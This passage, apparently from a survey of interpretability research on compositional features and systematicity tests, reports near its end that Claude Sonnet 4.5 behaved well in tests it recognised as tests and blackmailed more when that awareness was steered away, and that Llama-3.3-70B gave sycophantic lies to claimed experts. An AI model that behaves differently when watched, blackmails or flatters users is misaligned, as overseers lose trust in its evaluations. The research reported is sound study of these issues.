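If changing a concept always moves the embedding by the same step, researchers can learn that step from one combination and apply it to another. With an R² of about 0.5, they should expect this to work only some of the time.

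### Sparse features and compositional variables

The spillover that Mueller and colleagues found may have a more basic cause than badly trained autoencoders. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that sparse autoencoders are designed to find the wrong kind of variable, because good summary variables are compositional and not sparse.

He imagines a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the user's request to fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use only those numbers to determine what shapes to draw. A sparse autoencoder trained on these later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". Yet the later layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw a unicorn, even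 if none had appeared in its training data.

The fifty numbers would pass a recombination test, because any furriness can go with any length of tail, much as a gas can have any combination of temperature and volume. The test can't be applied to the animal features, because if the giraffe feature is on, the elephant feature is almost certainly off, and there is no right answer for what the model should draw when both are on. Since each sparse feature carries so much information about the others, Bushnaq thinks an algorithm that generalises well would compress them into fewer variables.

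One reply is that a language model does far more than draw animals. A set of variables that covered every task would be enormous, and most of its capacity would be used for absurd combinations, such as the height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb. A model works on roughly one task at a time, so its variables can be sparse across tasks and still combine freely within each one. An autoencoder with a limited number of features might then find the fifty animal variables after all, because using a thousand features for animals would leave too few for other tasks.

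If this reply is right, recombination tests should pair variables that belong to the same task. That fits the definition of the test, which excludes pairs for which the algorithm gives no answer. The reply helps less with Mueller and colleagues' results, since tense, voice, sentiment and domain can all vary freely within a single sentence.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more broadly that methods that analyse each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features that help describe the activations, rather than the features that the model's own computations use. For example, an autoencoder could describe the activations for red and blue squares and circles with four composed features, such as "red square", or with two colours and two shapes. A preference for sparsity favours the description with fewer active features, whether or not the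 later layers use those features. With one object in each picture, the composed description needs one active feature and the other needs two, so sparsity favours "red square". With more colours and shapes, if three of each were active together, the composed description would need nine active features and the other six, so sparsity would favour separate colours and shapes.

One objection is that the choice hardly matters. The effects of "red square" and "red circle" together determine the effect of "red", so researchers can work with either list. The paper answers that if researchers need the later computation to find out which features the model uses, the activations alone weren't enough.

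Interventions do involve the later computation, but even the recombination test may not settle this case. Suppose the activations are an exact sum of a colour part and a shape part. If researchers learn the step from blue to red on squares and add it to the activations for a blue circle, they get the ordinary activations for a red circle. The model will then respond correctly even if its later layers just look up each of the four combinations in a table. To rule out a table, researchers need to test a combination that was absent from the training data, like Bushnaq's unicorn, or a value beyond those in the training data.

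A model might also use both kinds of feature at once. In another of Bushnaq's examples, a language model represents a thousand animals as points in a space of fifty attributes. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, while others respond to furriness in any animal, perhaps to predict an allergy. "Elephant" is a mixture of all fifty attributes. If the attributes are perpendicular and contribute about equally, increasing "elephant" by 1 changes each attribute by about 1/√50, or 0.14.

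Critics of this example object that such a model has no representation of an elephant apart from its attributes, so it couldn't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq accepts that the model can't attach arbitrary attributes to an elephant, but points out that it can still add "pink" to "elephant" as long as only a few features are active at once. A "cute rabbit" would come out slightly cuter than "cute" on its own, which he finds a fair description of how associations work in his own mind.

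In a model like this, editing "elephant" would spill over into size however well researchers chose the feature, because being large is part of how the model represents elephants. Some of the spillover in language models could have the same cause. This explanation is less convincing for tense and sentiment, since nothing about the past tense makes a sentence more positive.

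## Putting familiar items into new roles

Tense and sentiment each have their own set of values, so a researcher can pair any tense with any sentiment. Sentences and lists are harder to recombine because the same item can appear in several positions. For example, "cats" can be the subject or object of a sentence. Researchers call the position a role and the item in it a filler. A recombination test must check whether an interpretation still works when a familiar filler appears in a familiar role, but the two weren't paired in the data used to fit the interpretation.

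### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up one vector for each word. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then have the same representation, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Later layers can recover which words were present, but not who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists call the task of attaching each item to its role the binding problem.

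One solution is the tensor product, Smolensky's contribution to the dispute of the 1980s. Each filler has a vector *f*, and each role has a vector *r*. To represent a filler in a role, we multiply every entry of *f* by every entry of *r*, which gives a grid of numbers written *f* ⊗ *r*. The sum of these grids represents the whole sentence.

As a small example, we can represent cats as (2, 1), dogs as (1, 3), the subject role as (1, 0) and the object role as (1, 1). We leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Each cell of the table shows the two rows of a grid.

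| Sentence | Subject part | Object part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (3, 3) | (3, 1), (4, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (1, 0), (3, 0) | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (3, 2), (4, 1) |

The two sums have the same first column, (3, 4), which is cats plus dogs, but their second columns differ, which distinguishes the two sentences.

We find which filler has a given role by unbinding. Each role has an unbinding vector that gives 1 when multiplied by that role's vector and 0 when multiplied by the other's. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In this example, they are (1, −1) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Multiplying the rows for "cats chase dogs" by (1, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), or cats. Multiplying them by (0, 1) gives (1, 3), so the object is dogs.

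We can also use this scheme to predict how the network represents new pairings. Suppose we have seen birds only as an object, and the grid for that pairing has the rows (4, 4) and (2, 2). Unbinding gives (4, 2) for birds, and binding this to the subject role gives a grid with the rows (4, 0) and (2, 0). This is how the network should represent birds as a subject, though we haven't seen an example. If the network instead had an unrelated code for each pairing, we couldn't infer anything about the code for birds as a subject from the code for birds as an object.

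### One concept, several features

A network that binds fillers to roles may contain several features for the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, explain this with a simpler scheme, in which the network stores an ordered pair (*x*, *y*) as *x* + *Ay*, where *A* is a fixed matrix. A concept with vector *v* appears as *v* in the first position and as *Av* in the second. A sparse autoencoder would probably list these as separate features, although they differ only in position. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give three versions of each concept. With a tensor product of two items, *m* concepts could produce as many as *m*² features, one for each combination.

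A 2023 catalogue of features seems to contain an example of this. It has one feature for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions.

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes a poor direction for steering it. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each word's activation, changing it from *t* to *t* + *At*′, where *t*′ is the previous word's activation. Let *v* be the direction that represents toxicity in the current word. If a toxic word comes just before a harmless one like "the", its toxicity appears at "the" only as *Av*. A probe trained on such harmless words will find *Av* and predict well. But subtracting *Av* everywhere removes only the toxicity of previous words. If the model's prediction of the next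 word depends more on the current word, the edit will have little effect.

A feature for cats, found on sentences in which cats are the subject, might do nothing when cats are the object. This failed recombination test would show that the feature isn't a general variable for cats, but the model could still represent cats systematically if one matrix converts all the subject features into the matching object features. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for such a matrix. If it paired up many apparently redundant features, that would be strong evidence that they are echoes, or transformed copies, of one another.

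Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledged in 2024 that these arguments were conjectural. They reported mixed evidence on whether real networks use anything like tensor products, with largely negative results for CLIP and some positive signs in recurrent networks.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives a good example from OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on 20 million games of the board game Othello to predict legal moves. Earlier researchers had shown that linear probes can read the whole board from the model's activations. Each of the 64 squares can hold the current player's piece, hold the opponent's piece or be empty, and the probes use a separate direction for each possibility, which makes 192 directions.

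Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a shared map that turns an activation into a grid. The probe combines the grid with a square's vector and a state's vector to score whether that square is in that state. It reached about 99% accuracy with 56,582 learned numbers, while the 192 separate directions used 98,304. When the square vectors had enough dimensions, the directions implied by this probe were almost perfectly aligned with those ordinary probes had found independently.

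To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers edited the state of one or more squares and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. The model made almost no errors, even after several edits at once. But edits with the ordinary probes worked just as well, so the result isn't evidence for shared vectors over 192 unrelated directions. The researchers also tried a range of edit strengths for each test case, which makes success easier. Successful edits for a square and a state that never occurred together in the data used to fit the probe would be better evidence for shared vectors.

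In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) show how tensor products would account for several familiar findings. If a network represents lists of numbers as tensor products, subtracting its representation of (2, 1, 7) from that of (2, 5, 7) cancels everything except the second position. The difference depends only on the change from 1 to 5 in that position, so it should be the same as the difference between (3, 5, 0) and (3, 1, 0). In small recurrent networks, this kind of arithmetic on the activations picked out the right list 99.2% of the time. The same change in the third position would give a different but related vector. On this account, a probe for the second position performs unbinding, which recovers the number bound to that position.

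Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to simple subject-verb-object sentences. The fit explained over 90% of the variation in the activations of three models built to produce sentence embeddings, but at least 60% for three general language models.

### Replacing a representation with a formula

The most extensive search for this structure is McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Smolensky is one of the four authors. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

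1. Choose a trained network and an activation that should contain a whole list or sentence.
2. Describe every input as a set of fillers and roles. For the list Q, M, Z, the roles might be first, second and third.
3. Fit a vector for each filler, a vector for each role, and a final linear map *W* with an offset *b*, so that *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b* is as close as possible to the real activation.
4. On new inputs, replace the real activation with the output of the formula, and count how often the rest of the network still produces the entire correct answer.

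The linear map is needed because a network's activations are lists, not grids, and because the network may have stretched or rotated the structure. The third step uses only the network's activations, not its answers, so DISCOVER is less vulnerable to the problem with flexible alignment maps, which can get a perfect score by learning the task themselves. A tensor product with given roles is also a very restricted formula, and it often fails.

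McCoy and colleagues started with networks trained to reverse lists of up to six letters. They tried five ways of assigning roles to the letters. Counting positions from both ends worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, while counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense because the network has to start its answer with the last letter. So did giving every letter the same role, which ignores order.

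They repeated this with four kinds of network and three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving). With positions counted from both ends, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 cases and above 99% in the others. Another scheme, which defines a letter's role by its two neighbours, did worse in every case even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. So having more numbers to adjust doesn't by itself explain the method's success.

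They then tested seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They used the activation at the full stop after a list or sentence, which could contain information about all the preceding words. To check that it did, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from that activation. When they gave this network the formula's output instead, it correctly reconstructed every sentence like "The spy helped the poet".

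On more complicated sentences, the formula often worked better than the real activation. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, reconstructions were right 71% of the time from real activations and 96% from the formula. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has the structure in an imprecise form, which the formula cleans up. The comparison somewhat favors the formula, because the researchers gave it the right words in the right positions, while the activation may have lost some of them. Still, the reconstructing network was trained only on real activations, so it could hardly have worked so well on the formula's output unless the two shared a format.

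A separate network can read this structure, but that doesn't show that the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS alone, with six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the activations at all 25 layers for every part of the prompt that varied between examples, then let GPT-OSS produce the answer. With roles designed for each task, the largest average gap from the model's own accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

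### Editing one filler or one role

If a representation is a sum, researchers can edit it by subtracting one part and adding another. To change the third item in a list from Z to U, they subtract the formula's vector for Z in third position and add its vector for U in third position. The rest of the activation, including anything the formula doesn't capture, stays the same.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and the edits had the intended effect 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

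An edit could also move an item to another role. After one such edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should respond as if the economists were the polite ones. When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase, which means changing several pairs at once, worked 89.2% of the time.

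Such an edit might change only a word's place in the sequence and leave its grammatical role alone. To check, the researchers compared pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in grammar. For example, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place in both of these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
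- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

If only word order mattered, the edit for the first sentence would also work on the second. Across the comparisons, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the type of sentence they were meant for. On the other type, most worked less than 10% of the time, but a few worked much more often, up to 61%. GPT-OSS evidently represents grammatical roles here, though in some constructions it doesn't separate them cleanly from word order.

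The edits also show that some of the information about a word's role is in the activations at later words. Editing only the activation at the word itself changed the filler almost as well as editing every later word too, but it was much less effective at changing the role. A researcher who looked for the role of "polite" only at that word would therefore miss part of it.

### Pairs withheld from the fit

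These results don't rule out a list in which every pairing of filler and role has its own unrelated code. If DISCOVER has enough dimensions, it can assign codes this way, and the formula will fit just as well. An edit then only replaces one item on the list with another. To find out whether the parts combine, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings when fitting the formula, then tested it on inputs that contained them. This is the most direct recombination test so far of how networks represent structure.

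For the networks that process letters, they withheld A from the first position, B from the second, and so on up to F in the sixth. They also withheld each letter from the matching position counted from the right. The data for the formula still included A in other positions and other letters in the first position. For the language models, they withheld ten nouns from each position. When they used lists, they also withheld further nouns for choosing the settings. None of the networks had these gaps in its own training data.

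The results were compared with a demanding chance level. If a test list contains three pairings that DISCOVER never saw, the formula might still indicate which three letters are left over and which three positions are empty, even without any systematic structure. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match them, so guessing would succeed one time in six. For *n* withheld pairings, the chance level is 1/*n*!.

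At first the formula failed completely on some of these tests. McCoy and colleagues then added a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary in the filler and role vectors, which makes it harder to store a separate code for each pairing. They chose the strength of the penalty using one set of withheld pairings and ran the final test on another. The table shows scores from the first set.

| Model and task | New pairings per input | Chance | Without penalty | With penalty |
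|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b, list of five nouns | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, list of five nouns | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-13B, list of five nouns | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, code | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, three sentence tasks | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the first three rows, every noun is in a position it never occupied in DISCOVER's training data, and the reconstruction is still usually perfect. In the final test, results stayed well above chance for the middle layers of all seven language models and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic when the inputs contained several new pairings. Results did not stay well above chance for the first layer of some language models or for one kind of letter network, the standard transformer trained to interleave.

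The penalty probably did not create the result for the lists, though it made a very large difference there. McCoy and colleagues also applied DISCOVER to networks they had built by hand, some with systematic binding and some without. DISCOVER handled new pairings only when the network had systematic binding. The zeros in the table probably show that an unrestricted formula can fit familiar pairings in many ways, most of which are useless for new ones. An interpretation can therefore fail a recombination test because of how researchers fitted it, even when the network has the structure they were looking for.

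The failure in arithmetic is harder to explain. Editing a number worked well when DISCOVER had seen the pairing, so GPT-OSS does use the information. GPT-OSS may begin to calculate while still reading the problem. Its activations would then contain partial results as well as the numbers, and a sum of separate parts for each number can't capture a partial result such as a product.

### What the withheld pairs leave open

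Most of these tests used sentences with a fixed template. In the passive task, for example, every sentence had a subject like "the librarian behind the painter who advised the reporter" and an object with the same structure. This helps because, if sentences vary, a noun withheld from the subject role might still appear in the subject's position with another role, and DISCOVER could use that information. But in a fixed template the subject is always the second word, so success doesn't show whether "scientist" generalised to a new grammatical role or only to a new position in the sequence. The edits that moved "popular" separated role from position, but they didn't use withheld pairings.

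The researchers also chose the roles. This is less of a problem than choosing groups after seeing the failures, because they compared several schemes and the poor ones failed clearly. But DISCOVER can succeed with roles finer than the network's own. If a network counts positions only from the left, a formula that uses positions from both ends can match it by ignoring the position from the right. A good fit therefore doesn't mean that the network makes every distinction in the scheme. Earlier work had let DISCOVER form its own roles, and McCoy and colleagues expect that broader kinds of text will require something similar.

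These experiments contain no range test. Every filler and role is a separate symbol with its own vector. Even in arithmetic, 3 is no more closely related to 4 than to 9. The formula can put a familiar number in a new position, but it has no vector for 10 or for a seventh position in a list of letters. Tensor product theory allows fillers that vary continuously, so a combined test is possible in principle.

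The network had already seen the pairings that were withheld from DISCOVER, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to predict what a model will do. Networks often do badly on pairings they have not seen, such as "hedgehog" as an object when they have seen it only as a subject. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop compositional representations only for the pairings it encounters in training.

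Their example is word2vec, an older system that gives each word a vector. On an optimistic reading of the evidence, its vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to its vector for "queen". But word2vec just stores a vector for each word. If "queen" had never occurred in training, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place, even though a researcher could calculate where that is. Similarly, DISCOVER could predict a good activation for "hedgehog" as an object even if the network fails to produce it. Writing that activation into the network would show whether its later layers can use it.

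### Four verdicts on a representation

McCoy and colleagues start from the representation. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, propose rules for starting instead from a systematic behaviour and working out whether a proposed representation is responsible for it. The rules build on Vegner and colleagues' distinction between systematic behaviour and systematic representations, and lead to one of four verdicts.

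| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | Researchers can't reliably recover the proposed signal, or what they recover isn't tied to the behaviour |
| Present-only | They can recover it, but interventions don't adequately show that the model uses it |
| Causal-use | They can recover it, and interventions on it work better than matched controls and pass two further checks |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, conflicting or too close to call |

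"Unsupported" doesn't mean that the representation is absent, only that these particular tests didn't support it.

Cao and Wang tried the protocol on T5-small, a language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They trained it to translate sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. They then generated 96 matched sets of seven sentences, each set based on one meaning, such as brisk Freya helping careful Kira. One sentence expresses that meaning in a simple active form, and another expresses it in a form that may be passive or contain a relative clause. The other five each change one thing: the person who acts, the person acted on, both names, which person has which role, or which person is brisk and which is careful.

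The model learned from 64 of the sets. These included passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but no sentences with both. All six sets with this combination were among the 32 held out for testing. The trained model translated every held-out sentence correctly.

In this protocol, researchers swap the proposed signal between matched sentences, remove it, or copy it from a simple sentence into a harder one with the same meaning. They compare each effect with the strongest of several controls, such as a signal for the wrong role, a shuffled signal, or a change that helps the decoder in general. They also reject interventions that rely too much on off-manifold states (internal states unlike those the model normally produces) and effects that appear on average but not on the sentences where the explanation predicts them.

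In one of the sets, swapping the role signal had an effect of 0.512, against 0.181 for the strongest control, an advantage of 0.331. The protocol converts such an advantage *x* into a score between 0 and 1,

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*x* − 0.245)/0.05)),

where 0.245 is a boundary that Cao and Wang set beforehand using networks built to deserve particular verdicts. An advantage of exactly 0.245 scores 0.5, and 0.331 scores about 0.85. Copying the signal into the harder sentence had an advantage of 0.303, and removing it also did more damage than the control did. About 71% of the interventions passed the check for realistic activations, where the minimum is 60%, and 57% passed the check on individual sentences, where the minimum is 50%. The verdict for this set was causal use.

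### Binding, geometry and the 41 known cases

Cao and Wang compared two explanations of the model's success. The binding explanation is that the model has signals that mark which name fills which role. The geometric explanation is that the relation is spread over more complex objects, such as subspaces that depend on the verb or links between successive steps of the output. A model could use both mechanisms.

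Binding received the verdict of causal use in all five training runs and under all 487 alternative settings of the rules that still gave the calibration networks their intended verdicts. Geometry received the verdict of unsupported just as consistently. Both verdicts also held in three runs of T5-base, a larger version of the model.

The negative result on geometry is much narrower than its name suggests. Cao and Wang searched 36 candidate objects, 12 in each of three classes. A class reached the final test only if at least eight of its candidates passed a first screening. Only four passed in each of two classes, so only the third class, links between steps of the output, reached the final test, and all 12 of its candidates failed. The result for that class is fairly convincing, because the same search found such a link every time in networks built to depend on one. The other two classes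 had no similar check. The search didn't include curved manifolds or the features of sparse autoencoders, so the result is no evidence against the circles and helices that other researchers have found.

To test whether these rules are worth following, Cao and Wang assembled 41 cases in which they knew by construction whether the model used the signal. It did in 7 of them.

| Rule for declaring causal use | Wrong in the 34 non-causal cases | Right in the 7 causal cases |
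|---|---|---|
| The signal is decodable | 13 | 7 |
| An intervention on it has an effect, without further checks | 7 | 7 |
| The full protocol | 1 | 7 |

These results support the usual warning about probes and show that unchecked interventions can mislead too. Part of the protocol's advantage comes from its option to give no verdict, which it used in six cases. All six must have been non-causal, since it got every causal case right, and the unchecked interventions made six more errors than the protocol did. Giving no verdict is better than giving a wrong one, but the protocol may not have established that the signal was unused in those cases. With only 34 cases, its one error is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

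The protocol is weakest at distinguishing a signal the model uses from one that is only present. To test this, Cao and Wang built networks whose encoder still had the signal but whose decoder had weakened access to it. The rules for binding identified one of two such networks in a held-out test, and the rules for geometry identified one of three.

The testbed is also very small, and a program generated all its sentences from templates, which makes exact comparisons possible but leaves out most of what makes natural language difficult. Only six of the 96 sets contain the construction missing from training, so most of the evidence for binding comes from familiar constructions. When Cao and Wang tried the binding tests on 96 sentence pairs from SLOG, an existing benchmark that is also synthetic, the verdict was causal use for two training runs and undetermined for the third. They haven't tried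 the protocol on any large language model.

McCoy and colleagues withheld pairings of filler and role while they fit an interpretation, which the protocol also doesn't require. Researchers could therefore conclude that a model causally uses a signal in sentences about Freya and Kira without checking that the signal works for a name they had studied only in the other role. Matched sets would make that check fairly easy to add. Researchers could fit the role signal on sentences in which Freya is never the one who acts, then try to write her into that role.

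## Whether the standard is necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

A feature can fail the range and recombination tests and still help a model reach the right answer, as research on arithmetic has shown. Attempts to detect lying have turned up features that pass both tests but represent something other than the concept they were labeled with.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to narrow rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

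No single rule determines the answer. To see how rules can combine, suppose three apply to 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every answer it favours. The first is the real rule above, and the other two are invented.

| Rule | 148 | 158 | 163 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
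| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, wins because it is the only number that satisfies all three rules.

Suppose a researcher labels the first neuron "size of the answer" and runs a range test by increasing its activity. Doubling the activity gives 158 four points and 168 three, so the output is still 158. The model never outputs 258, however much the researcher increases the activity.

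A feature can fail the range test, as this neuron does, and still be causally important. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule, accuracy on the prompts covered by the rule fell by an average of 29%, from about 95%. Accuracy usually fell less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

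### Whether a narrower label saves the standard

A defender of the standard can reply that the neuron failed only because it had the wrong label. If the label were "adds support for answers from 150 to 180 in subtraction", it would imply nothing about 258. The neuron would only have to add the same support whichever other rules apply, and in the simplified example it does. On this view, systematicity tests whether a label fits a feature, so a feature that fails under a broad label may pass under a narrower one.

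This reply seems right, but finding the narrower label can be difficult. Nikankin and colleagues compared the prompts that most activated a neuron with the prompts a rule covered, and assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap met a 60% threshold. Some neurons stayed inactive on prompts their rule covered, which may help explain Llama3-8B's mistakes. On average, prompts the model got wrong had more neurons whose rules covered them than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

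A label can also be too narrow. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes features in small language models that seemed to have quite specific meanings, judging by the text that activated them most. But in the computation Smith was studying, they simply indicated whether a noun was singular or plural.

A group of narrow neurons may also work as a broader variable. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents causal evidence that separate groups of neurons produce the different digits of an answer, and finds such groups in a wide range of models. If the groups are independent, changing the one for the tens digit should turn 158 into 178 without affecting the other digits. Sums that carry a 1 would be a demanding test, because the tens digit then depends on the units. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for numbers in models including GPT-J, one of the four that Nikankin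 and colleagues studied. The narrow rules could take their inputs from a representation like the helix, so finding them doesn't show that the model lacks a general variable for number.

### Knowledge without a feature

Smith mainly argues against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. This is roughly the view that a model's whole computation consists of features with simple meanings, so a complete enough list of features would explain the model. He objects that a model might know something without having a feature for it.

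He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that a system behaves according to it without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may select one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep. Researchers could find the choice in the program's internal states but not the reasons for it, which may be spread across the whole search. Similarly, many separate circuits could together make a language model follow the rule for how a knight moves, even though none of them represents the rule.

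If Smith is right, researchers who fail to find a systematic variable for deception can't conclude that the model is unable to deceive. His argument is a weaker objection to using the standard to test features researchers have already found, because it concerns what a list of features leaves out.

Some features also can't be tested for generalisation because they represent isolated facts. For example, a model can't derive a singer's birthday from other facts it has learned, so a feature for that memorised birthday has nothing to generalise to. Another interpretability researcher has proposed that features lie on a spectrum from memorised inputs, through groups of inputs that the model treats alike, to computational primitives, which are the basic variables of the model's algorithm.

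Features in the middle can still be useful. Software testers often divide a program's inputs into groups that it should handle the same way, and test a few from each group. Computational primitives are much harder to identify. In one small network trained to add numbers on a circle, researchers first described a component as multiplying, then as taking the difference of two approximate squares, and finally as approximating an integral.

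### Sides and corners

Passing both tests doesn't settle what a feature represents. Suppose a model answers questions about polygons, and researchers find a feature for the number of sides by studying shapes with three to six sides. They set the feature to 9. The model now gives the perimeter of a shape with 2-centimetre sides as 18 centimetres, and the sum of its interior angles as 1,260 degrees. Both answers are right for nine sides, and the feature works equally well for shapes with other colours and side lengths.

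The feature would also pass all of these tests under the label "number of corners", because a polygon has as many corners as sides. The tests show that the model has a variable, but not which of the two labels is correct. An open zigzag of three lines could distinguish them, since it has only two corners. But if the proposed algorithm covers only polygons, the tests exclude zigzags by definition.

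Joshi and colleagues make the general point that what an experimenter can distinguish depends on what the experimenter can do. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only someone who brings a magnet near them can tell them apart.

In philosophy, a theory of content is an account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. According to Williams and colleagues, such a theory should explain why a state represents cats and not cat-shaped things. The explanation might appeal to the inputs that activate the state, the examples the model learned from, the behaviour the state causes or its relations to other states. The range and recombination tests mostly examine a feature's effects, so they leave much of this question open.

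The ambiguity between sides and corners is harmless because the two labels lead to the same predictions about every polygon. Ambiguity matters when a feature tracks a proxy, something that accompanied the concept in every test but may not later. The recombination test can expose a proxy only if someone thinks to include cases where the proxy or the concept occurs without the other.

### Three views of the standard

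On one view, systematicity is necessary for having a concept. This view applies something like Evans's Generality Constraint to features, so a feature that separates true from false statements about cities, but not about medicine, doesn't represent truth. The argument is that labeling a feature "truth" implies that it works in all of these cases, so the label is false if the feature gets many of them wrong. This standard is strict, and people probably don't always meet it. It also treats a feature with one odd exception the same as a feature that works on a single topic, unless its defenders specify how many exceptions they will allow.

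On a second view, systematicity comes in degrees and is evidence about how widely a label can be trusted. Williams and colleagues describe a similar proposal about belief by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who set out four requirements for a model's internal state to count as a belief and suggest that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as one. Researchers applying this view to features would report where a feature works and where it stops working. Such reports make good use of partial successes, but they provide little information about cases unlike any that researchers have tried.

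The third, pragmatic view requires only that a feature serve its purpose. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now prefers to measure its progress on concrete tasks that stand in for a safety goal.

Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that the researchers didn't need a full understanding of the model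 to do something useful.

The same example shows why the content of a feature can still matter. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but they didn't all make it more likely to blackmail someone in the tests. Researchers therefore need some way to decide which vector's effect on blackmail reflects how the model would behave in ordinary use.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the search for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares using methods that work for unknown reasons to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. He thinks researchers who know why a method works can better judge which changes to a model would break the method. One critic replied that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The critic added that if the aim is only to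 answer particular questions more reliably, it isn't clear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

Pragmatists also consider generalisation. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception, so it recommends testing on different data. Pragmatists differ from the strict view in the range of cases they require a feature to handle.

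### One kind of lie and then another

Deception is a useful case for comparing these views, because developers can train a detector on lies they know about but most need it to catch lies they don't know about. Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something the speaker doesn't believe. Deception is broader because it includes misleading someone without saying anything false.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the type it was trained on and did well on the other four.

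The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect these, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and suggested a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The probes also did badly when a prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, which made true statements the unexpected ones.

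The second failure is less worrying, because a true statement in a role-play isn't a lie by the usual definition. Some of the sycophantic answers may not be lies either, since a model might reasonably revise its belief when an expert disagrees.

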